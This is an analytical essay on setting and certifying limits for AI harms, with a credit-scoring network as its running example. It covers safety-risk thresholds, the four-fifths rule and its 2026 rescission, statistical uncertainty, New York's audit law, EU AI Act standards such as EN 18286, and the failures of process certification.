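Fields with physical risks have set such limits for decades. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally tolerate. For members of the public, on whom someone else imposes the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

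Between these figures, an employer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a guard on a machine would cut each of 50 workers' yearly risk of death from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years, the guard would prevent 50 × 0.0004 × 20 = 0.4 deaths on average. HSE's guidance valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the benefit is about £400,000. The employer must fit a guard that costs £100,000 but could probably refuse one that costs £10 million. If the case goes to court, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

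Little of this carries over easily to the credit-scoring network. HSE can compare a mine with a chemical plant because it counts deaths in both, but a wrongful refusal, an intrusion into someone's spending and a decision nobody can explain have no common unit. HSE could also check its limits against long records of fatal accidents. A bank has no such record of wrongful refusals, and the network may change before anyone has compiled one.

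Consent is another difference. Workers have some choice about taking a dangerous job, earn a wage for it, and they or their families can claim compensation after an accident. This is probably part of why their limit is ten times looser than the public's. An applicant does not choose the network, gains nothing from being refused, and usually cannot claim compensation because they never find out the refusal was wrong.

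The contrast is easy to exaggerate. People who live near a chemical plant may not have consented to it either, and regulators still set a limit for them. The £1 million figure is also a value judgement. The missing unit seems to be the most serious obstacle, because without it nobody can say whether a precaution costs too much for the harm it prevents. For example, if a second network narrowed the gap in approvals by eight percentage points and cost the bank €2 million a year, there would be no agreed way to decide whether that cost was "grossly disproportionate".

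### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit for unequal treatment comes from American employment law. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of applicants from each group whom an employer selects:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If the ratio is below four fifths, or 0.80, federal agencies have generally treated it as evidence of adverse impact on that group.

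According to Dan Biddle, a specialist in employment testing, a panel advising California's fair employment commission in the early 1970s was split over whether to set the threshold at 70% or 90%, and compromised on 80%. Four federal agencies adopted that figure in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

The 0.80 ratio was never a strict pass mark. The guidelines say that a smaller difference may still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and that a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Nor is a ratio below 0.80 in itself illegal. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that once a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A fire service could therefore defend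 a strength test that far fewer women than men pass by showing that the job requires that strength.

### The rule in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has turned against the rule and the legal theory behind it, disparate impact. The theory resembles indirect discrimination in EU law and does not require intent to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to drop disparate-impact claims from its enforcement, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

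On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, rely on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders disagree, arguing that the Supreme Court has for years enforced the bans on disparate impact and intentional discrimination without finding a conflict between them. They also object that the opinion would presume selection procedures to be job-related, which would make them much harder to challenge.

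The EEOC then planned to withdraw its interpretive guidelines from January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a 2–1 vote on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection standards. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) describes another 2–1 vote that day, which ended large companies' yearly reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. NPR's article doesn't mention the guidelines, so TrustList's account still needs confirming.

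Withdrawing the guidelines would leave the statute in force. National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and the EEOC has said that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Employers would still be liable but would lose the official method for defending a procedure. Courts would still have to decide how large a difference is too large, with less guidance than before. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records needed to analyse selection by race, sex and ethnicity, and without those records nobody can calculate the ratio.

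### Lending and fairness software

The rule has spread beyond hiring. American lenders and their consultants use the same ratio to look for unequal approvals, often with 0.80 as a warning level. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2015) turned the rule into a mathematical definition for machine learning, and several fairness toolkits now calculate the ratio.

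Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object to using the four-fifths ratio as a pass mark for fairness in *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact*. In law, the ratio only opens an inquiry into whether the practice has a good justification and whether a less harmful alternative exists. A software package that labels a system "fair" because its ratio is 0.81 leaves out that inquiry.

A ratio that suits hiring may suit lending badly, because employers reject most applicants while some lenders accept nearly all of theirs. Suppose a lender approves 99% of one group and 90% of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.91, well above the 0.80 pass mark used in hiring. But the lender refuses 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are ten times as likely to be refused. Anyone who applies the 0.80 mark to lending has to check whether it is better to compare approvals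 or refusals.

### A ratio of 0.75 from 200 applicants

In the loan example, the bank approves 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 60 of 100 from group B. The ratio is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But another 200 applicants would have given a somewhat different figure, and a tester can estimate how different. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of a ratio, because its error is more symmetrical. The 95% interval is:

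ln(0.75) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − 0.60)/60 + (1 − 0.80)/80] = −0.288 ± 0.188

The 60 and 80 under the fractions are the numbers of people approved. Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. It excludes 1, so the tester can be fairly confident that the network approves group B less often. But it includes 0.80, so the tester can't tell from this sample whether the network passes or fails.

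Now suppose a second network approves 80 people from group A and 68 from group B. Its ratio is 0.85, with an interval from about 0.72 to 1.00. The result for each network depends on what the standard says about uncertainty:

| Rule in the standard | First network (0.75) | Second network (0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the uncertainty | Fail | Pass |
| The authority must show that the ratio is below 0.80 | Pass | Pass |
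| The provider must show that the ratio is above 0.80 | Fail | Fail |

Ignoring the uncertainty leads to many mistakes. About one sample in four of this size would give a figure above 0.80 for the first network if its true ratio is 0.75, and the same share would give a figure below 0.80 for the second if its true ratio is 0.85.

### Sample size and the burden of proof

A limit of 0.80 is therefore incomplete without a statement of how much data the provider needs and who has to prove what. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, uses the term "decision rule" for part of this, namely how to account for measurement uncertainty when stating that something conforms.

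More data would resolve the loan example. If the approval rates stayed at 0.80 and 0.60, the upper end of the interval for their ratio would fall below 0.80 once each group had about 850 applicants. An authority that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 0.75 would need about 1,700 applicants per group.

The burden of proof also affects how much data a provider collects. A provider benefits from testing on few people if the authority has to prove a failure, but has a reason to test on more if it has to prove a pass itself, as the European draft on bias reportedly requires. However, some acceptable networks will then fail because too few people from a group have applied. Requiring the provider to prove a pass is probably still the better default for a system that can deny people housing or credit, because the provider controls the data, not the people affected.

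A standard should also specify what happens when the result is inconclusive. It could let the provider sell the network on condition that the provider repeats the test by a fixed date, using applications received in actual use. The standard should also limit how many times a provider can test before reporting, and specify how to account for multiple comparisons. Even if a network treats ten groups exactly like the reference group, ten independent tests at 95% confidence would flag at least one of them about 40% of the time.

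### New York publishes the ratios

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but doesn't say which ratios are too low. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check each tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity before the employer uses it and every year after that, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

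For tools that give a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 48% of women and 52% of men score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, and this includes 3% of the women and 7% of the men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but can leave disparities affecting the smallest groups undetected.

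*Null Compliance* (2024) found little evidence of compliance with the law. Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, looking for the documents much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no such tool, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the definition. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one to which it doesn't apply, which is the difficulty the paper's title refers to.

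Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it doesn't clearly define the tools it covers or what makes an auditor independent. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three quarters never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

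Vague definitions and weak enforcement contributed more to these failures than the missing pass mark did, and a limit of 0.80 would not have made the helpline work. But the lack of a pass mark does affect what publishing a ratio can achieve. An employer can post a ratio of 0.50 and still comply with Local Law 144, while one that posts nothing may never hear from the city. Because a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue, a cautious employer has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

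### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves open

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) find four value choices in this seemingly technical requirement. Their example is a system that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The developer has to choose a metric. Suppose 2 moles in 1,000 are melanomas. A system that labels every mole harmless is right 99.8% of the time and finds no cancer. Accuracy also treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. The developer could instead count each missed melanoma as some number of false alarms, but this assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against unnecessary appointments, which some people would reject.

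If the developer uses several metrics, it must also decide how to balance them. Recall is the share of melanomas that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A popular way to combine them is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the pass mark is set on F1, two very different systems can get the same result. A system with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 has an F1 score of 0.64, as does one with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, but the first misses a tenth of melanomas and the second misses half. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting precision and recall separately, though they note that whoever sets a limit for each must still decide how to weigh one against the other.

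A developer also has to choose whom to test the system on. The test data can match the population by sex, age and ethnicity and still include too few older Black women to show how well the system works for them. Matching every combination would take a very large dataset, so the developer has to decide which groups matter most.

Human performance is a natural benchmark for the pass mark, but the developer still has to choose between an average dermatologist and the best one. The right level also depends on how the system is used, so the same software could be accurate enough in one setting but not in another. If a hospital uses it instead of yearly check-ups by a dermatologist, it should do better than dermatologists. If a family doctor uses it as an extra check, a lower level may be enough.

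Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" because high-risk uses vary so much. They expect the harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to focus on procedure. It would require providers to select metrics, justify them and document the results, but would probably leave the value choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act.

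The argument is convincing for a single threshold that covers melanoma, credit and policing, but less so for a narrow use. It doesn't rule out a minimum recall for melanoma apps that family doctors use as an extra check, provided that somebody with the authority to set one is willing to do so. According to the paper, even task-specific standards are unlikely to contain such figures, because standards bodies tend to avoid contested moral questions and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates.

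### Fixed limits or the provider's own

A fixed limit for all providers makes their systems comparable. Suppose one provider accepts an impact ratio as low as 0.70 for its network and another requires at least 0.90. If the first network has a measured ratio of 0.75 and the second 0.85, with enough data to be sure of both, the first passes its provider's test and the second fails, although the second is more equal. A bank that chose between them by their test results would pick the less equal network. Letting providers set their own limits also penalises the one that chose the stricter limit.

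Fixed limits are also easier to enforce. An authority that finds a ratio of 0.65 can point to the number and act. If the provider chose the limit, the authority has to show that the choice was unreasonable, which means understanding the provider's market and probably arguing at length with its lawyers.

However, a fixed limit can lead to the wrong decisions. In the loan example, even a perfect network would approve 80 people in group A and 60 in group B, so its ratio of 0.75 would fail the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.80, the bank would have to lend to four people in group B who wouldn't repay, or refuse five in group A who would. Some governments might want the four extra loans, for the reasons discussed earlier, but hardly anyone would want the five refusals, even though either change would satisfy the rule.

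A fixed number also gives a provider no reason to improve once it has passed. The number itself can be arbitrary, as FRIAct's cut-offs admittedly are. The four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80 is little more than a compromise between 70% and 90%, although it has given employers and courts a shared starting point for nearly 50 years.

The safety regulators' approach suggests a way to combine the two. A standard for credit scoring could set a minimum ratio for every network and require providers to go further where they reasonably can. Or it could use the ratio as a trigger for review, as the Uniform Guidelines did. A provider whose ratio fell below 0.80 would have to find the cause, show that the network's decisions reflect real differences in repayment, and look for a less unequal alternative. A network that had merely learned to avoid certain postcodes would probably fail this review, which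 the perfect network could pass.

Using the same trigger for every provider makes them comparable, and the review can still take context into account. But someone has to judge whether the provider's explanation is good enough, so two authorities could still reach different decisions about the same network. The committee would also have to choose the trigger, but a bad trigger would do less damage than a bad ban, because the immediate result would be an unnecessary investigation or a missed one.

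## Certifying the process when the effect cannot be certified

Most published standards on AI ethics specify steps an organisation must take, such as assessing its risks, testing its system and keeping records. They let the organisation decide how much harm it will accept.

One reason to certify the process is that a general standard has to cover very different uses. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that a rate of missed cases acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. Certifying the process is also more practical, because an auditor can check whether a bank reviewed its test results without settling what fairness means, and the bank's procedures stay much the same when it replaces its neural network. Finally, Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems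 to have a quality management system, so a standard written to support that article has to be about management.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control the AI it develops or uses. Top management must adopt an AI policy and set objectives. Staff must assess the risks and how an AI system could affect individuals and society, and choose measures against the risks. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must record which ones it applies and justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, review the results and correct any problems it finds.

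An outside body can certify all this. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the certificate shows that a bank has criteria and follows them, not that its applicants would accept them. A certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope, so a bank could have its chatbot team certified and leave out its credit-scoring team.

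ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on one of these tasks, the impact assessment. It covers when to carry out and repeat an assessment, and who should do and approve it. The written record should describe the system, its data, its setting, the people affected, and the foreseeable benefits and harms, including harms from failure and misuse. Organisations cannot be certified against the document because it contains recommendations and no requirements. A bank that says it followed ISO/IEC 42005 has told its customers how it organised the assessment, but not what the assessment found.

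### The first harmonised standard

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything".

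CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for public enquiry, defines quality as meeting the legal requirements, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also covers customers' expectations. The draft requires the provider to write a strategy for complying with the EU AI Act, give named roles responsibility for each part of it, and run a risk management system. The provider must turn the law into specific requirements for its AI system and test the system against them. It must also control changes and suppliers, monitor the system after release, and keep written evidence of nearly all of this.

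An annex to the draft sets the limits of the presumption of conformity by matching the draft's clauses to articles of the Act. The presumption covers quality management, monitoring after release and the basic duty to have technical documentation. It covers risk management only if the provider's system also complies with Article 9, which has a separate standard. Data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness also need other standards, most of which are late. The provider of a credit-scoring network could therefore be presumed to comply on quality management and still have to show by other means that the network is accurate enough.

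The draft improves on older safety standards in one respect. It counts interference with fundamental rights as harm and notes that harm can be psychological, societal or economic, so a wrongful refusal now fits the definition. But it gives no scale for such harm, and its definition of severity includes a note that no numerical measure is implied.

A provider gets the presumption by following the standard, and needs no certificate to claim it. It may still buy one to reassure customers.

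The American counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, is looser. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance with four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST doesn't certify anyone against it and explicitly declined to prescribe how much risk is tolerable. NIST moved closer to measurement in 2025, when it began writing "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can take over and develop, including one on testing and evaluating AI systems. A shared way of planning and reporting tests would make two banks' results easier to compare, though each bank would still decide which results were good enough.

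### Who does the checking

The AI Act lists its high-risk uses in eight groups. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in groups 2 to 8, which include credit scoring, hiring, education and policing, must assess their own systems without a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products). The first group is biometrics, such as face recognition. Providers in this group may either assess themselves or use a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body.

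For AI inside products such as lifts or medical devices, manufacturers follow the procedure in the law on that product. In its 2026 amendment, the European Union clarified that putting high-risk AI into a product does not automatically mean a notified body must assess the product. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of a self-assessment. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. Nobody outside the company has to see the documentation unless an authority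 asks for it.

There is a case for letting providers assess their own systems. Professional certifiers mostly have experience of physical product safety, and a recital of the Act gives this as a reason for limiting outside assessment at first. Without agreed tests for effects on rights, a notified body would also largely repeat the provider's paper check, for a fee. Still, a lift without AI can face stricter outside scrutiny than software that decides who gets a loan.

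Two groups of providers have lighter duties. The European Union extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. Banks that build their own networks can meet most of Article 17 by following existing governance rules for financial firms, but risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting still apply in full.

### An auditor visits the bank

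Suppose a bank has built its own credit-scoring network, chooses to follow EN 18286 in full, and hires an outside auditor. Under the draft's clauses, the auditor would first read the description of the quality management system and check who is responsible for what. The auditor would then probably pick one legal requirement and follow it through the files. The Act requires appropriate accuracy, so the files should contain a written minimum for the network, for example that it must approve at least 80% of the applicants who would repay. They should also contain a test plan that includes this minimum, a result for the version now in use, a record that someone reviewed the result, and a plan for monitoring the same figure after release.

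The auditor would also look at staff training records, checks on bought-in data, the list of changes to the network, the complaints file and the log of nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. These are some things the auditor might find:

| Finding | Does it count as a failure? |
|---|---|
| The test plan has no limit or other criterion for an acceptable result | Yes |
| The test report is for version 3, but the bank has moved to version 4 without reviewing the change | Yes |
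| Staff fixed a fault and kept no record of it | Yes |
| The bank's requirements demand equal error rates and equally reliable approvals for groups that repay at different rates | Yes, because requirements must not conflict |
| The bank never spoke to applicants | No, because consultation is only a recommendation |
| The network refuses 18% of the people who would repay, and the bank's limit is 20% | Probably not |

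The fourth finding is that the bank tried to satisfy more measures of fairness than can mathematically be satisfied at once, a failure it could correct by dropping whichever measure it liked least. In the draft's example on consultation, asking workers is "essential" when a provider develops a hiring system. But the clause it illustrates does not require consultation, since the provider only "should consider" it.

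Certification auditors usually grade the problems they find by severity. They might delay the certificate over a missing test limit, but would give the bank a few weeks to fix a single missing signature.

Suppose two banks each receive 10,000 loan applications a year, 8,000 of them from people who would repay. The first bank has set a limit of wrongly refusing 5% of these people, and its network refuses 4%, or 320. An officer reviews every refusal and tells the applicant the main reason. The second bank has set a limit of 20%, and its network refuses 18%, or 1,440. It sends refused applicants a form letter. Both banks justified their limits, tested against them and kept the records, so both pass certification.

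A market surveillance authority could still argue that a limit of 20% isn't "appropriate" under the Act, but the second bank would have well-organised documentation to present.

### The objection that certificates give false assurance

People tend to read a certificate as a statement about the product. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) encouraged this reading by telling consumers to expect "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". It is unclear how such safeguards helped the 1,440 people whom the second bank refused. Critics of process certification argue that a certificate misread in this way is worse than none, because customers and regulators stop checking the product for problems.

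The closest precedent in EU law is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that for years filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that assessed the company's quality system, visited eight times up to 2008, always with notice, and didn't test the implants or look at the business records. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU law on medical devices now requires surprise audits.

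Social audits have failed in a similar way. In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi. A few weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers fire safety.

These cases are weak evidence of how often certificates mislead, because nobody reports on certified factories that had no fire. Comparative studies are more useful. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. He argued that an undemanding seal attracts the firms that most need to look respectable. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped its yearly check in more than 1,000 cases.

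In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a field experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors reported about 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that about 59% did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less. The auditors' incentives seem to have mattered more than their competence, which is a concern for a law under which most providers assess themselves.

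Some evidence suggests that certifying a process can improve outcomes. ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, is like ISO/IEC 42001 in that it certifies how an organisation manages its impact, and it sets no limit on pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified American facilities cut their emissions more than comparable uncertified ones. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that the benefit depended on what facilities did after the audit. Those that used the standard in their daily work did better, but certified facilities that neglected its routines did no better than uncertified ones.

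A process standard can improve results, but the certificate alone doesn't show whether it has. Researchers could tell in the case of pollution because it can be measured independently, but a bank's wrongful refusals are much harder to check from outside.

### What the records are good for

Defenders of process standards reply that records let people challenge a company later. If the second bank has written down a limit of 20%, it can't claim after a scandal that it never expected so many wrongful refusals. The AI Act requires providers to keep their documentation for ten years, and authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask for it. Without such records, an investigator trying to establish what the bank knew would have to rely on the memories of people who may have left.

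The implant case only partly supports this reply. A patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The evidence may well have been on site all along, but it was no use while nobody read it. Applicants are also badly placed to start a challenge, because they can ask the bank to explain the AI system's role in a decision about them but have no right to see the test plan or the limit.

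Another reply is that process standards can eventually become tests. If every lender had to record its rate of wrongful refusals, an authority would know after a few years what rates are typical, and a committee could use this to propose a limit. This works only if lenders measure the same thing. If fifty banks each justified a different metric, their results could not be compared. Even good figures would only show what is usual in lending, which may not be acceptable.

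Bisconti and Galisai think that much of this can start now. They accept that many AI systems give slightly different results each time, so a test can't require identical output. They propose redefining reproducibility as the stability of a measured property. A laboratory first fixes everything it can, including software versions and the random numbers the system uses, and takes a baseline measurement. It then varies the conditions in ways that resemble real use and reports how much the result changes.

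For the credit-scoring network, the baseline might show that the bank approves 90% of good applicants in one group and 86% in another, a gap of four points. Across 20 runs with small changes to the data, the gap might range from 3.1 to 5.2 points. A second laboratory should find a similar range, but would not have to reproduce the four-point gap exactly. If the bank's limit were five points, some runs would pass and others would fail, so the standard would also need a rule for mixed results.

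Bisconti and Galisai combine such checks with risk management. For each hazard, the provider names a control, a test of the control and a person responsible. The provider sets out the argument in an assurance case, a document that links each claim about the system to evidence and states any remaining risk. It also decides in advance which changes will require a new assessment. General standards would supply these methods, and separate profiles for medicine, banking or transport would set the limits.

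The engineering case is convincing. Most of the parts already exist in other industries, and a repeatable measurement of the gap would be clearly better than a record that somebody measured it. But the scheme is still a proposal, and the paper reports no trial in which several laboratories applied it and got consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai also say little about who should set the limits in the banking profile. They write that tolerance for error depends partly on "societal expectations", which committees have struggled to agree on. A profile would at least narrow the disagreement from AI in general to loans.

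### What monitoring can add after release

Some effects don't exist until people use the system. Before release, a tester can't know whether loan officers will question the network's refusals, whether a recession will change who applies, or whether applicants will understand the letters they get. The draft of EN 18286 requires the provider to monitor each system for as long as anyone uses it, and to draw on feedback from the people affected.

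Complaints are especially useful for revealing problems that nobody thought to test for, although a low number of complaints may only mean that people have given up. Suppose twelve refused applicants complain to eight branches over six months. Each branch sees only one or two unhappy customers, but reading all twelve letters together shows that nine come from seasonal workers whose income the network had averaged over the wrong months. The draft lets a provider define a breach as a number of events within a period, so the bank could decide in advance that five similar complaints in three months will trigger an investigation. To do this, it would need a central file, consistent labels for complaints, and a link from each complaint to the version of the network that made the decision.

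The draft gives providers at most two days to report a serious incident to the authorities if it disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if it involves a death and 15 days otherwise. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents. These deadlines suit a power cut better than discrimination, which has no obvious moment when it happens. A refused applicant's file won't show that the bank would have accepted the same person from another ethnic group. The duty to report begins only once the provider has found a causal link or thinks one reasonably plausible, so a provider that never compares groups may never have to report.

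The comparison needs data that are slow to arrive, sensitive or held by someone else. Repayments take years to come in, whereas the Act's general minimum for keeping a system's logs is six months (banks keep theirs under the rules for financial records). Checking for bias may require data on applicants' ethnicity. And when a software firm sells the network to a bank, the firm must monitor it, but the bank holds the records of repayments, complaints and officers' decisions. To address this, the draft requires the provider to include monitoring requirements in the instructions for use when they are needed to reduce risk. A contract requiring the bank to share these data with the firm would probably be more reliable.

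Another drawback of monitoring is that it detects harm only after people have suffered it. Where nobody knows the right limit in advance, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages. The bank could use the network for 5% of applications at first, have officers decide the same cases independently, and expand its use only if the differences turn out to be harmless.

### Harms that no single deployer sees

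Some harms would not show up even in perfect records at every bank. Suppose five banks serve a town, and each wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that all five would refuse the same good applicant would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five bought the same network and fed it the same data, they would refuse the same people, and 1 in 10 good applicants could not borrow from any of them. Each bank's error rate is 10% in both cases, so auditing a single bank could not distinguish them.

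Even banks that use different software share credit records, so their decisions are not fully independent. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people more often than chance would predict. To detect this in lending, somebody would have to link refusals across banks. A credit bureau could partly do so, since it can see when a person has made five enquiries and taken out no loan. A market surveillance authority could at least use the fundamental rights assessments that banks submit to learn which of them use the same network.

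EU law already requires some assessment of effects on society, but mainly from the largest online companies. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess risks such as damage to public debate and elections, and pay for independent audits. These assessments are also the EU's starting point for examining AI systems that form part of such services. Requiring them makes sense for a company that reaches tens of millions of people and can observe much of the effect itself. A regional bank can't observe its effect on society in the same way, so an authority or a researcher with data from many banks would have to assess it.

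Harms from making the technology are further still from the deployer. Chips need mined metals, and data centres need electricity and water. In the draft of EN 18286, the clause on environmental impact is only a recommendation. The draft defines affected persons as people affected by the use or misuse of an AI system. A family whose well has run dry beside a mine doesn't obviously fit that definition, because the harm occurred before the system existed.

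Such harms look negligible when divided among users. If training a language model took 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 14,000 European households use in a year, and a bank's chatbot accounted for a millionth of the model's use, the bank's share would be 50 kilowatt-hours, which no bank would list as a significant impact. The figure is meaningful only for the company that trained the model, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption. Energy is easier to account for than mining because it can be metered. To account for mining, a chip buyer would have to trace metals through several layers of suppliers, and would mostly receive certificates about the suppliers' processes.
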